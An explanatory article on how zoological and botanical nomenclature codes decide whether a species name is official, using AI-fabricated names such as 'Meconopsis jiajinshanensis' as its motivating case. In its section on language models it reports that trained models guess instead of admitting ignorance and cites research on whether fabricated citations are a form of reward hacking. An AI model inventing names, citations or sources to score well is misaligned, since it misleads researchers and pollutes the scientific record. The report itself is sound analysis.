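# What the rules for naming species teach about grounding AI scientific claims

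## What makes a species name official?

The scientific name of a species is a two-part name in Latin form, such as *Apis mellifera* for the honey bee. Biologists coin these names under international rulebooks, called nomenclature codes, which set out what an author must publish before a new name counts. Many of the requirements exist because naturalists have long had to deal with names that somebody invented, mistook or never documented. AI systems now add to the problem by writing identifiers (names or codes meant to pick out one thing) that do not exist or belong to something else. These include species names, gene codes, database accession numbers and citations.

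One such name, *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*, appeared in an online discussion about exchanging seed, where gardeners used it for a new species of *Meconopsis*, the genus of the Himalayan blue poppies. Botanists at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh traced the name to a page on the Chinese botanical website iplant.cn. The page gave the plant's real scientific name, *Meconopsis balangensis* var. *atrata*, but Google's automatic English translation had turned the plant's Chinese common name into something that looked like Latin. The botanists captured the translation in a screenshot in December 2024. Somebody had mistaken the word for a real scientific name and begun to use it, and other people had passed it on.

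The false name *M. jiajinshanensis* looks real, though nobody intended to deceive. Jiajinshan is a mountain in Sichuan, and *-ensis* is the ordinary Latin ending for "from" a place. The real name *balangensis* comes from another Sichuan mountain in the same way, and a botanist with a new poppy from Jiajinshan might well have chosen the name that the software produced. But no botanist had published *M. jiajinshanensis*, described a species under it or attached it to a specimen. The seed traders did have a real plant in mind, but botanists class it as a variety of *M. balangensis*. By giving it a species name, the translation introduced a claim that nobody had made, that the plant was a separate species.

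The Edinburgh botanists coordinate the World Flora Online Plant List, a consensus list of the world's mosses, ferns, conifers and flowering plants. They call made-up names "zombie names" because they keep coming back once they are in circulation. Deleting one from the database does not help, because the botanists need to recognise it the next time it appears. Most erroneous names used to come from handwritten labels on dried specimens and from misreadings by text-scanning software. A specialist has to trace each one to its original place of publication, and because there is no global register of plant names, a name missing from every database may still be genuine. Checking a name that software made up easily can therefore take a taxonomist a good deal of time. The botanists expect many thousands more, but they base this forecast on this one episode and a small trial in which an early version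 of ChatGPT made up over half of the plant names they asked for.

### Who makes the rules

A taxon (plural taxa) is any group of organisms that biologists treat as a unit, such as a species or a genus. In *Apis mellifera*, the first word names the genus, a group of related species, and the second identifies one species within it. A fuller citation adds who published the name and when, as in *Apis mellifera* Linnaeus, 1758.

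One nomenclature code governs the names of animals and another those of algae, fungi and plants, while bacteria and viruses have their own. The codes are independent, so *Ficus* is the correct name for both the figs and a genus of snails, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN), which writes the animal code. ICZN's *Introduction* to the code describes how nineteenth-century exploration brought in a flood of new species, which zoologists working separately often named twice. A committee that included Charles Darwin proposed rules in 1842, and a zoological congress at Leiden appointed the first commission, of five zoologists, in 1895. The fourth edition of the code is in force, and in early 2024 a committee was preparing a fifth. The code has been under the International Union of Biological Sciences since 1973, according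 to ICZN's *Preamble*, but it is not law. Zoologists follow it to avoid chaos, and the Commission rules on cases that people bring to it but does not look for offenders.

Botanists make their code by vote. It descends from a set of laws that Alphonse de Candolle published in 1867, and the current, 18th edition, the Madrid Code, came out on 21 July 2025. The International Association for Plant Taxonomy (IAPT), whose journal prints the proposals for changing the code, gives this history in its *International Code of Nomenclature for algae, fungi, and plants*. An International Botanical Congress, which usually meets every six years, amends the text. IAPT's *Preface* (2025) to the new edition records that 173 people met for five days in Madrid in July 2024, with 606 possible votes including those of their institutions, and accepted 134 of 433 published proposals. The changes took effect on 27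 July 2024, about a year before the book was published, so Nicholas Turland, chair of its editorial committee, wrote a guide for other botanists to use in the meantime, Turland (2025), *From the Shenzhen Code to the Madrid Code*. Mycologists amend the chapter on fungi at their own congress.

### What the codes leave to the taxonomist

Both codes govern names. Whether a species is real is a question for taxonomy, the science of working out which organisms belong in which group. Nomenclature is the work of finding the correct name for a group once a taxonomist has defined it. Linnaeus placed the lion among the other cats as *Felis leo*. Zoologists later made the taxonomic decision to split that genus, and under the rules of nomenclature the lion became *Panthera leo* (Linnaeus, 1758), where the brackets show that the species has changed genus since Linnaeus named it. Evidence can overturn a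 taxonomic decision at any time, whereas questions of nomenclature are closer to those in law or bibliography, because they depend on what somebody published, when, and with what attached.

The separation is deliberate. The first principle in the animal code is that it "refrains from infringing upon taxonomic judgment". In the Madrid Code the same idea takes a more technical form. Publishing a name in the proper way creates the name, and implies nothing about the limits of the taxon except that the type specimen falls inside them. (The type specimen is the preserved specimen to which a species name is permanently attached.)

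One of the code's own examples shows that a properly published name may not be the correct one. In 1922 the botanist Ducke published a new genus, *Vexillifera*, for a single species. A similar genus, *Dussia*, had been published in 1892. Both names met the rules. In 1924 Harms united the two genera, and the correct name for the united genus is *Dussia*. A botanist who thinks Harms was wrong can keep using both names without breaking any rule. Whether *Vexillifera* is the correct name for those plants therefore depends on how a botanist classifies them, but it remains a properly published name either way.

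A name does not have to suit the organism. Under the Madrid Code, the purpose of a name is to refer to a group and indicate its rank, not to describe it. Swifts are still called *Apus*, from the Greek for "without feet", although they have feet. So nobody can tell whether a name is official by checking whether it makes sense, and a name that fits the organism may be made up.

### From a new species to an official name

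Zoologists call a name that meets their code's requirements "available", and botanists call it "validly published"; either way it is an officially established name. For plants, algae and fungi the checklist is in IAPT's *How to … Write a protologue for a new species (or infraspecific) name*, the protologue being everything that an author publishes with a name at its first official publication. The animal code has asked for much the same since 2000. In order, the steps are these:

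1. The author publishes the name in a lasting form that other people can consult, either in print that reaches libraries or in an online edition that nobody will alter afterwards.
2. The same publication carries a description of the taxon, or a diagnosis, which is a statement of how it differs from others.
3. The author designates a type specimen and names the collection that keeps it.
4. For a fungus, the author must also obtain an identifier from a recognised registry and print it with the name, whereas registration is voluntary for plants and algae and the animal code demands it only for works published electronically.

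No one has to agree that a species exists for its name to become official. Neither code requires peer review. The animal code excludes names for hypothetical animals, but no official checks new names against that rule. An author must supply things that other people can examine, and anyone who chooses to can judge them.

The poppy name *M. jiajinshanensis* did not reach the second step. IAPT's *How to … Effectively publish a new name* explains that the botanical code accepts online works only as PDFs with an ISSN or ISBN, so neither an HTML web page nor a thread about seeds counts as publication. Wider use on garden forums would not have made the name any more official, because the code does not consider how many people use a name.

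### Priority

Sooner or later two names land on the same species. The codes then apply the principle of priority, by which the oldest officially established name wins. ICZN's example is a pair of parasitic wasps, *Trichopria aequata*, which dates from 1858, and *Trichopria isis*, from 1980. Zoologists now think that the type specimens of both belong to one species, so its name is *T. aequata*. If somebody shows that there are two species after all, *T. isis* comes back into use, since losing to an older name does not cancel a name. (Zoologists call the winner the "valid" name and botanists call it the "correct" one, which is confusing, given that "validly published" means something else in botany.)

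The oldest name normally takes priority, counting from the work of Linnaeus. The starting date for flowering plants, conifers and ferns is 1 May 1753, the official date of his *Species plantarum*, and for animals it is 1 January 1758. Strict priority would occasionally replace a widely used name with a forgotten older one, so both codes allow exceptions. *Wahlenbergia*, a genus of bellflowers, keeps its 1821 name by special decision, although *Cervicina* is eight years older. Zoologists may, under certain conditions, set aside an older name that nobody has treated as valid since 1899.

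Only officially established names count for priority. If an author publishes a name without a description or a reference to one, the name has no priority. If a later author publishes it properly, it is attributed to that author and dates from then. The word *jiajinshanensis*, for example, is still available in *Meconopsis*. A botanist could publish it next year, with a description and a type, for a different poppy from the same mountain. The old forum posts would then be using an established name for the wrong plant.

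### How a language model writes a name

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which engineers train on a huge body of text until it predicts well how a text will continue. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time. Google Translate has used neural networks since 2016 and now also uses Google's Gemini language models. The Edinburgh botanists blamed a language model for the poppy name, but an ordinary translation network could have produced it too, because both learn the patterns of Latin plant names from their training text.

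The model does not look a name up at any point in this process. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's output is so often right in form but wrong in fact. A model trained on enough text seldom misspells, because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one birthday from others, because birthdays follow none. The argument uses an imaginary test in which the model sorts statements into valid and invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate when it sorts, apart from some correction terms that are usually small. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model sorts badly and so must also write badly. They also recover an earlier result, which implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from that training should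 get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three chatbots that did not search the web each gave a plausible but wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

Species names are only partly predictable. A model can learn from thousands of examples that a poppy from a mountain is likely to be called *Meconopsis* something-*ensis*, but it needs the published record to know which of the possible names a botanist has published. For a rare plant, that record may be one paper.

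Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which could teach a model to admit that it does not know, often teaches it to guess instead. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Citations show a similar pattern. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking for sources sharply raised the share that were fabricated in models that had been through this later training, but not in untuned models overall. The models tested were openly downloadable and smaller than the leading commercial systems, and Naboulsi leaves open whether the training rewards are the cause.

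Engineers can also connect a model to a search engine or a database. Google Cloud's *Grounding API* documentation defines grounding as the ability to "connect model output to verifiable sources of information". More broadly, grounding means tying a statement to any source or object outside the AI system that someone can check it against, such as a web page or a specimen in a cabinet. To be officially established, a species name must now have such ties, through a publication that identifies a type specimen in a named collection. These ties do not make the taxonomy right. *Vexillifera* has a publication and a type, but botanists who follow Harms still do not use the name.

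A name can exist and still be applied to the wrong species. *Apis mellifera*, the honey bee's name, is a mismatched identifier when it is printed under a photograph of a wasp. The poppy name *M. jiajinshanensis* is a nonexistent identifier. It looks right, but no botanist has established it and no registry lists it. Looking up both names in a good database will raise doubts about the poppy's name but won't reveal that the honey bee's name is on the wrong insect.

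## Why does a name without a description not count?

A new name published without the required description, or a reference to one, is a *nomen nudum*, Latin for "naked name", and has no standing under either code. Nobody can tell from the word alone which organism the author meant, so if two people later use it for different plants, nobody can show that either is wrong.

Botanists call a name published without a description a "designation" rather than a name. IAPT's glossary to the previous edition of their code uses that term for anything that looks like a name but has not been validly published, and the Madrid Code prints such words in quotation marks. For animals, ICZN's *Glossary* defines a nomen nudum as a name that fails Article 12 of the code if published before 1931, or the stricter Article 13 if published later.

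### Description and diagnosis

The botanical rule, Article 38 of the Madrid Code, requires the author of a new name to supply a description or diagnosis of the taxon, or refer to one already in print. A description must explicitly state at least one feature of the taxon. A diagnosis is a statement of what, in its author's opinion, distinguishes the taxon from others. "Leaves hairy, flowers yellow" is a description, even if twenty related plants have hairy leaves and yellow flowers. "Differs from its nearest relative in having yellow flowers, not white" is a diagnosis. Either is enough, although the code recommends giving both. Earlier editions required a description but didn't define the term.

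A description tries to cover the variation within a species, while a diagnosis is meant to help people identify the organism quickly. The botanist Renner (2016) argues that descriptions rarely capture that variation, partly because biologists know thousands of species from only one collection each.

ICZN's *Article 13. Names published after 1930* requires zoologists who name a new taxon to state in words characters "purported to differentiate the taxon". A character is any attribute that people use to recognise or classify organisms. The older rule, ICZN's *Article 12. Names published before 1931*, also accepts an "indication", which can be a reference to an earlier description or a picture of the animal. Even under the older rule, mentioning a common name, a locality, a host, a geological layer, a label or a specimen is not enough.

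Until 1908, botanists also accepted a drawing in place of a written description of a new plant species if it came with an "analysis", a figure showing details that help with identification. Vellozo's 1831 plate of the fern "Polypodium subulatum" showed only part of a frond, so the name didn't count until his written description came out in 1881.

The language of the description has also mattered. Descriptions of most new plants and fungi had to be in Latin from 1935 to the end of 2011, and since 2012 they may be in Latin or English. On 9 April 1936 Degener published the Hawaiian plant "Schiedea gregoriana" with a description in English. The next day Caum and Hosaka published *Schiedea kealiae*, now the official name, with a description in Latin based on part of the material that Degener had used. Readers could presumably have recognised the plant from Degener's English description, so his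 name failed on a formal requirement. The animal code recommends a widely used language but does not require one.

### Where the line falls

The Madrid Code's clearest example of a name that doesn't count is "Egeria". Néraud used it in 1826, in Gaudichaud's botanical volume on the voyage of the ship *Uranie*, without a description, a diagnosis or a reference to either.

Siebold wrote more about "Musa basjoo", a banana, in 1830. He reported that it came from the Ryukyu Islands, that it barely survived the winter and that people made linen from its leaves. All of this may be true, but the code does not count it as a description. The code excludes statements about economic, medicinal or culinary use, cultural significance, cultivation, geographical origin and geological age, along with purely aesthetic features. Siebold mentioned no part of the plant except the leaves, and he did not give their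 shape or texture. His account might fit any other plant from those islands with leaves suitable for making cloth equally well. The name became official in 1867, when Miquel published a diagnosis.

Dvořák and Dadáková came closer in 1977 with "Crepis praemorsa subsp. tatrensis", a subspecies of a plant in the daisy family. They wrote that it differs from the ordinary subspecies mainly in its karyotype (the number and form of its chromosomes) and the length of its achenes (small dry fruits). But they did not say whether the achenes are longer or shorter, or how the chromosomes differ, so a reader with a specimen would know what to measure but not what result to expect. The name did not count because a diagnosis must include how the features differ as well as which ones do.

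The description of how a new group differs from others can be very brief. In 1909 Clements separated the fungal genus *Epilichen* from *Karschia* with little more than the remark that it is parasitic on lichens, whereas *Karschia* lives on dead matter. The name counts, although the code states that such a meagre diagnosis "is not good practice".

Botanists who disagree about a borderline case can ask for a binding decision, which goes through two committees and then to a later congress. One such decision accepted *Brugmansia aurea*, which Harrison had described in an 1837 account of a garden visit. He wrote that the plants were about two feet high, with golden yellow flowers about the size of those of a related species. Another accepted *Ascomycota*, the name of a very large group of fungi, on a diagnosis of two Latin words meaning "spores intracellular". But flower colour was not enough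 for the new names in the 1839 edition of *Sweet's Hortus britannicus*, a catalogue with a table of the colour and lifespan of every plant. In many genera the entries were the same for all the species, so the editor clearly did not mean them as descriptions. Telling a thin description from none can therefore require judging what the author was trying to do.

### A DNA sequence and a percentage

Zoologists ran into a similar difficulty when authors began to describe species by their DNA. Article 13 requires characters "in words", and it was unclear whether a string of letters standing for chemical bases qualified. In February 2024 the president of the Commission set up a task force on the question, which led to ICZN's *Declaration 47*. The declaration adds two made-up examples to Article 13.

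In the first example, Smith describes the species *Aus bus* in 2019 by printing a 1,021-base DNA sequence from the cytochrome-b gene that supposedly differentiates it from closely related species, and the description complies. In the second, Miller describes *Aus cus* in 2020 by stating that its cytochrome-b gene differs by 3.57% from that of a closely related species. This does not comply because it states no character that sets the species apart.

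The percentage gives the distance between two sequences but not the places where they differ. Over 1,021 bases, 3.57% is about 36 differences, and an enormous number of possible sequences differ from the relative's by that many. A zoologist with a new specimen could compare it letter by letter with Smith's sequence, but Miller left no sequence to compare it with. Unlike Miller, the botanists who described the *Crepis* named the features that differed, but they didn't say how they differed.

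The Commission voted for the declaration in a ballot that closed on 25 January 2025, and the International Union of Biological Sciences ratified it that March. The examples are mainly meant to guide zoologists until the fifth edition comes into force, and are not part of the code's binding text.

The ruling on *Aus bus* is lenient because Smith does not have to say which of the 1,021 letters are distinctive. Readers must find the sequences of the related species and work it out themselves. The commissioners had earlier argued for a stricter rule. In *Tightening the requirements for species diagnoses would help integrate DNA-based descriptions*, Rheindt, Welter-Schultes and colleagues (2023) complained that the codes define the requirements for a diagnosis poorly, and suggested that authors should have to give specific information on the distinguishing traits, in comparison with similar species.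 A bare sequence would probably not meet that requirement. The Madrid Code's own example of an acceptable molecular diagnosis, for the plant *Iresine borschii* (2016), does indicate how the new species differs from others.

### What becomes of a naked name

A naked name that is later published properly becomes official only from the date of that publication. "Loranthus macrosolen", for example, appeared around 1843 on printed labels that went out with dried plants from Schimper's journey in Abyssinia. The labels carried no description. Richard supplied one in 1848, so the name dates from that year. Botanists cite it as *Loranthus macrosolen* Steud. ex A. Rich., where "ex" means that the name was Steudel's but Richard made it official. If somebody had properly published a different name for the same plant in 1845, that name would have had priority, even though the labels were older.

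Under the Madrid Code, a name generally dates from the day its author meets the last of the conditions. The animal code works the same way, and a zoologist may even establish the same word for a different animal from the one its first user had in mind. Botanists advise against this for plants, but only in a non-binding recommendation.

Naked names can stay in use for a long time. Voigt listed "Dioscorea belophylla", a yam, without a description in 1845. Prain used "belophylla" for a variety of another yam in 1903, and in 1910 Haines raised the variety to a species, still crediting the name to "Voight". As with the *Loranthus*, the name seems to have referred to a real plant from the start, but the first person to use it had not described the plant.

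### Animals that exist only on paper

A name for an animal that nobody knows to exist does not count, even if it comes with a description. ICZN's *Article 1. Definition and scope* excludes names for "hypothetical concepts", which the glossary defines as concepts that, when published, contained no animal known to exist in nature, past or present. The animal existed only in the author's mind, "whether a prediction or not".

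The ICZN gives two examples, the Loch Ness Monster and the Hypothetical Ancestral Mollusc. The second is a respectable scientific reconstruction of what the common ancestor of snails, clams and squid may have looked like. Zoologists can describe its shell and foot in some detail and give reasons for each feature, but they have never found the animal.

Even a correct prediction does not make a name count. If a zoologist named a predicted animal and a collector found it ten years later, somebody would have to publish the name again, and it would date from the second publication. The animal code also excludes names that an author intends only for temporary reference.

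A related rule in botany requires authors to accept the names they publish. In 1821 Haworth wrote that "Conophyton" would be a good name for a group of succulent plants if the group proved to be a genus. Because this was only a suggestion, the name had no standing until N. E. Brown published it as *Conophytum* in 1922. In 1954 Havaas gave the lichen "Stereocaulon subdenudatum" a Latin diagnosis, but the name was not validly published because he marked it as provisional.

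### Pointing to the original

Many new names come without a description of their own. When a botanist moves a species to another genus, the new combination of genus and species relies on the description published with the older name, so the author must tell readers where to find that name. In 1882 a cryptic hint was enough. Watson moved a grass to the genus *Cymbopogon* with only the number "309", having explained on the same page that such numbers referred to a catalogue by Steudel, and the new name still counts. Since 1953 the author has had to give a full and direct reference, with the older name's author, place of publication, page and date.

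Under Article 41.7, citing an index such as *Index kewensis* or the *Index of fungi* is not enough. These indexes list names and where they first appeared. An entry is evidence that somebody published a name, but the description is in the original work. In 1954 Ciferri proposed 142 new combinations in the fungal genus *Meliola*. He left out the places of publication of the older names and told readers to find them in the *Index of fungi* or in lists by Petrak, so none of the 142 counts. A patient reader with a good library could have put the information together, but the code requires the author to do that.

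For names published since 1953, errors in the reference to the older name do not invalidate the new one, but omissions do. Botanists treat the published details of type specimens in much the same way. When Wen and Nie moved a vine to the genus *Nekemias* in 2014, they gave the wrong journal for the older name and dated it to 1877 instead of 1922, but their name is still valid. In 1991 Peerally cited the right paper for "Cylindrocladium infestans", but his name was invalid because he gave the page range of the whole article, 2288–2294, instead of the page or pages for that species. An author also cannot now replace the page number with a web address or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to an online article.

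The code accepts a date that is 45 years off but rejects a page range that contains the right page. This looks perverse, but one defence is that the code requires specific items, and a later botanist can correct an item the author gave but cannot supply one the author left out.

Even so, it is hard to say which citation errors are serious enough to make a new combination fail. In 2000 Porter and Johnson tried to move a Californian wildflower to the genus *Leptosiphon*. Their combination failed because they cited an 1849 book for the older name, which had appeared in a journal in 1904. The difference from the *Nekemias* case seems to be that Wen and Nie gave the right volume and page under a garbled journal title, whereas Porter and Johnson cited the wrong work.

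A reference to the wrong work is sometimes forgivable, for instance when that work contained no clue to the right one. Tryon, moving a fern in 1970, cited a 1905 book by Christensen instead of Baker's original publication of 1892. Christensen had not mentioned Baker's publication, so Tryon's name stands. Koyama, moving a sedge in 1956, cited an 1877 work in which Baker had explicitly referred to an earlier publication by Bory. Koyama could have followed that reference but did not, so his name for the sedge is not valid.

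### Descriptions that are false

None of these rules requires a description to be true. A botanical diagnosis only has to state what its author thinks distinguishes the species, and the characters in an animal description only have to be "purported" to do so. If Dvořák and Dadáková had written that the achenes of their *Crepis* were two millimetres longer than usual, they would have met the requirement for a diagnosis even if their measurement was wrong. Siebold may have been right about the linen, but his remark did not validate the name of his banana.

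Someone who knows how botanists write about poppies could write a convincing description of one that does not exist, including its petal colour and the length of its hairs, and it would satisfy Article 38. Zoologists do have a rule against hypothetical animals, but to apply it somebody has to ask for the specimen, because a careful description of an imaginary beetle looks just like a careful description of a real one.

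## What does a type specimen prove?

A reader who has only a description cannot tell whether it is accurate. Both codes therefore also tie a species name to a type specimen. The name belongs to the specimen's species, however badly the author described it, and anyone who doubts the description can examine the specimen. ICZN's *Article 72. General provisions* describes type specimens as "international standards of reference" that museums hold in trust for science.

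To name a group of animals, a zoologist identifies the type specimens that fall inside it and normally uses the oldest name attached to them. If no type falls inside, the group needs a new name. The zoologist still decides where the group's boundaries lie, so types let the code settle names without ruling on taxonomy, as ICZN notes among its principles. A type specimen need not be typical of its species, because it only fixes the name.

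The procedure worked this way for Hume's owl, *Strix butleri*, described in 1878. Ornithologists used that name for owls living from eastern Egypt to the Arabian Peninsula. In 2013 Robb, van den Berg and Constantine photographed an owl in Oman that seemed to be a new species, recorded its call and named it *Strix omanensis*, without depositing a specimen. Two years later Kirwan and colleagues compared the familiar owls with Hume's type specimen and found differences in both anatomy and DNA. Hume's specimen looked more like the owl from Oman. Because no type specimen belonged to the familiar species, it needed a new name and became *Strix hadorami*. The owl from Oman took the older name, *S. butleri*. In 2016 Robb, van den Berg and Constantine confirmed from new DNA evidence that their species was Hume's. *Revisiting the debate* (Campos, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) recounts the case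 as an example of the difficulties of naming animals from images.

Hume could not have mentioned DNA in 1878, but his material contained it. A description includes only what its author noticed and thought worth writing down, whereas later researchers can examine a specimen to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the author chose it.

### Holotypes, lectotypes and neotypes

A holotype is the single specimen on which an author bases a new species. Under ICZN's *Article 73. Name-bearing types fixed in the original publication (holotypes and syntypes)*, only the original author can fix a holotype, and only in the original publication. Earlier authors often based a species on several specimens without choosing one. Zoologists call these specimens syntypes. They carry the name jointly, so the name becomes ambiguous if they turn out to belong to two species.

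A later zoologist can solve the problem by choosing one of the syntypes as the lectotype. That specimen alone then carries the name, and nobody can make a different choice, according to ICZN's *Article 74. Name-bearing types fixed subsequently from the type series*. One example is the extinct marsupial "lion" *Thylacoleo carnifex*, which Owen described briefly in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1858, with a picture of a skull. In 1876 McCoy referred to the skull as the type, and everyone accepted it as the holotype. It later emerged that Owen had also used part of a lower jaw from a different place. Under the code, McCoy's remark now counts as the choice of a lectotype, so the name stays with the skull even if the jaw came from another species.

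Since 2000, a zoologist designating a lectotype has had to do so more explicitly, for example by writing "lectotype hereby designated." Writing only "lectotype: specimen X" is not enough, presumably because it might just repeat a museum label.

A neotype replaces a type that no longer exists. ICZN's *Article 75. Neotypes* allows one only where there is an exceptional need, such as real doubt about which species a name refers to. The author must explain why the original seems to be lost, describe the search for it, and show that the replacement fits what is known of the original and comes from as near to the same place as practicable. If the lost type turns up, it becomes the type again in place of the neotype, unless the Commission decides otherwise.

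Botanists use the same three terms, but their code also allows some illustrations to serve as types.

### What an author must put in print

Botanical authors have had to indicate a type for each new species only since 1958, under Article 40 of the Madrid Code. The author must give some detail of the specimen itself, such as the collector's name, the collecting number, the date or a unique specimen identifier. The place where the plant grew is not enough on its own. Since 1990 the author has also had to use the word "type" or an equivalent, and to name the one herbarium (a collection of preserved plants) or other institution that keeps the specimen.

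Botanists apply these rules strictly. Cheng's 1975 name "Gnetum cleistostachyum" was invalid because he designated two types, a male plant and a female one from different gatherings. In 1995 't Hart described a new stonecrop without naming a herbarium, and his name was invalid until he supplied one in 2002. The name of a yeast, "Rhodotorula portillonensis", was invalid in 2013 because its description placed the type in two culture collections. But the rules allow small ambiguities. Radcliffe-Smith cited a single type in the Paris herbarium for a variety of *Croton* in 2016, but the herbarium had four duplicates from the same gathering. The name was still valid, and other botanists chose one of the four as the type the following year.

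IAPT also recommends, but does not require, that authors print the specimen's permanent identification number. For example, the holotype of *Lycianthes lucens*, a plant Knapp named in 2022, is number 256314 in the herbarium of the Papua New Guinea Forest Research Institute. Anyone who doubts the description can ask for that specimen by number.

A type has to last, so a living plant cannot serve as one. The orchid "Dendrobium sibuyanense" was described before 2006 with a living plant as its type, and the name did not count. In 2006 Lubag-Arquiza and Christenson made the name valid by citing a published drawing instead. Since the start of 2007, illustrations have not been acceptable as types for new species, except for microscopic algae and fungi that are difficult to preserve, or impossible to preserve with the relevant features intact. A culture of a fungus or alga may serve as a type if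 it is metabolically inactive, for example through deep freezing, and since 2019 the author must state that it is. A March 2021 paper on "Trichoderma botryosum" left out this statement, so the name had to be published again that September.

The animal code requires less. ICZN's *Article 16. Names published after 1999* requires anyone naming a new species to explicitly fix a holotype or syntypes. If the specimens still exist, the author must state that they are, or will be, in a collection, and give the collection's name and location. The code only recommends actually depositing the specimen, so a zoologist who states that a beetle will go to a museum but never sends it has still met the requirement. The rule for neotypes is stricter, since a neotype must belong to a recognised institution by the time its designation is published.

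All these rules concern what an author writes about a specimen. A language model could write a plausible collector, date, museum and catalogue number for a beetle that nobody ever caught, and in print it would look just like a genuine type citation. Unlike an invented description, though, the citation gives the reader a museum to write to. If the curator finds the beetle, the reader can compare it with the description. If not, the beetle may be lost, on loan or still in the author's desk, so a missing type is a reason for suspicion but not proof that the author invented it.

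### Animals named from photographs

The animal code has a provision for pictures that many zoologists regard as a loophole. If an author designates a picture of an animal as the holotype, the code treats the animal shown as the holotype, and the loss of that animal does not in itself invalidate the choice. The rule about collections applies only to specimens that still exist, so an author can name a species from a photograph of an animal that nobody kept.

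In 2015 Marshall and Evenhuis, in *New species without dead bodies*, named a South African bee fly from two photographs. The fly seemed to mimic a carpenter bee, so they called it *Marleyimyia xylocopae*, after the bee's genus, *Xylocopa*. A second fly, *Nothybus absens*, followed in 2016, named from two photographs taken in China. *Absens* is Latin for "absent".

Zoologists were already arguing about the practice. In 2014 Minteer and colleagues had written that describing a species no longer required collecting a specimen, and that photographs, sound recordings and nonlethal samples would spare small populations. Krell and Wheeler replied that describing a species without depositing a specimen, when somebody could have preserved one, "borders on taxonomic malpractice". They added that a population that cannot survive the loss of one animal is probably doomed anyway. *Nomenclatural availability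 of nomina of new species should always require the deposition* (Nemésio 2009) had gone further and argued for making the deposit compulsory.

The issue with the bee fly was whether a photograph can show enough, rather than conservation. Defenders of photographic descriptions held that a good one often can, if it makes the new species easy to recognise and clearly distinct from every known species. *A commentary on the practice of using the so-called typeless species* (Shatalkin and Galinskaya, 2017) pointed out that this rules out any group in which specialists rely on internal structures or other features the photograph does not show. *Describing new species in the absence of sampled specimens* (Löbl, Cibois and Landry, 2016) called the practice "a taxonomist's own-goal" and predicted harm to museum collections. When *Nature* covered the case in 2016, *Species can be named from photos*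 (Pape, Allison and colleagues) complained that the journal had misconstrued it. Then 493 researchers who work with collections signed a protest, arguing that the rule about pictures exists to preserve old names from before zoologists routinely kept specimens, and that modern authors should not use it as a substitute for collecting.

The defenders accepted a picture as a type if it let other people recognise the species, while the critics wanted an object that others could examine for features the author had missed. The owl from Oman supports the critics, since zoologists identified it by comparing anatomy and DNA. If Hume had left only a photograph, nobody could have shown that the owl belonged to the species he had named. But the owl was real, the people who described it as new had documented it carefully, and their mistake came to light within two years.

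Scientific American's *Animal species named from photos* describes an older case that went less well. In 1994 Wallach and Jones named a Vietnamese snake, *Cryptophidion annamense*, from three photographs that a United States Navy medical unit had taken of a dead specimen during the Vietnam War. The specimen had been planned as a gift to the Smithsonian Institution, but its whereabouts are unknown. Other zoologists soon questioned whether the snake was a new species, and they could not examine the specimen to settle the matter.

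The Commission set up a committee in May 2016, with Krell as chair, and that November it voted on ICZN's *Declaration 45*. Of the commissioners, 21 were in favour, three were against and three did not vote. The declaration does not ban names based on lost or uncaptured animals. It adds four recommendations, under which an author should:

- explain why no specimen was preserved and why the species needs a name now
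- describe the attempts to catch one or to find one in existing collections
- consult specialists in the group beforehand
- document the animal as fully as possible, for example with several high-resolution images and DNA sequences.

An explanatory note suggests keeping a part of the animal that is sufficient for diagnosis when nobody can preserve the whole. A few feathers or a drop of blood from a released bird would still give later zoologists something to test.

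Krell and Marshall, from opposite sides of the dispute, then wrote a review together, *New Species Described From Photographs* (2017). They concluded that descriptions based on photographs comply with the code and are occasionally justified, but expected them to remain rare. They thought tighter restrictions on collecting might produce more of them. Since then, AI image generators have made photographs much easier to fake, which strengthens the case for keeping at least a feather.

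### Fungi known only from DNA

Mycologists have a larger version of the same problem. By sequencing the DNA in soil, water or plant tissue, they find large numbers of fungi that nobody has seen. Many of these are too small to pick out and will not grow in the laboratory, so mycologists have a sequence but no specimen. In 2017 Lücking and Moncada tried to name a genus, "Lawreymyces", and seven species in it by printing sequences of ITS, a stretch of DNA commonly used to tell fungi apart. None of the eight names was validly published. The Madrid Code still allows an illustration to be the type of a microscopic fungus, but a printed sequence does not qualify as an illustration because it does not depict features of the organism.

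A DNA sequence can serve as a description under both codes, as it does for the imaginary *Aus bus*. Whether it can also be the type is a separate question. Rosling, Millanes and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations and consequences of allowing DNA sequence data as types of fungal taxa*, emphasise that types are physical objects that other researchers can re-examine. Polina Degtjarenko reported in the University of Tartu Landscape Biodiversity Group's *At the International Mycology Congress* (2024) that opponents of using sequences as types similarly argued at the 2024 congress that a sequence is a description of the type material. They also feared that people would name large numbers of species at once.

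Two rival proposals went to that congress, and May and Hawksworth (2024) printed both with their supporting arguments in *Proposals for consideration at IMC12 to modify provisions related solely to fungi*. David Hibbett and eight colleagues wanted to allow a sequence of any length as the type, but only where nobody could reasonably obtain a specimen or culture with current technology. Inconvenience or a lack of facilities would not be a valid reason. The author would have to publish in an approved journal, give a diagnosis comparing the sequence with those of related fungi, and explain why there was no specimen.

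Marco Thines, who had signed that proposal, also put forward the other one with four colleagues. They argued that a single gene cannot separate the species in many groups of fungi, and that a type sequence can never yield more than the letters it contains. A specimen can yield new data long after it was collected. For example, researchers have sequenced the genome of the potato blight organism from plant specimens more than 150 years old, dating from the Irish famine. A botanist who distrusts a sequence from a specimen can also extract the DNA again, but if the sequence is itself the type, there is no specimen to check it against and any error in it is permanent.

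Thines and his colleagues therefore wanted to accept only genomes. Each genome would have to come from a single sample and include at least one unbroken stretch of more than 200,000 bases. If it later turned out to contain DNA from several species, the name would stay with the largest fragment and whatever else clearly belonged with it. They set the threshold partly to prevent people from naming species automatically and in bulk from short sequences.

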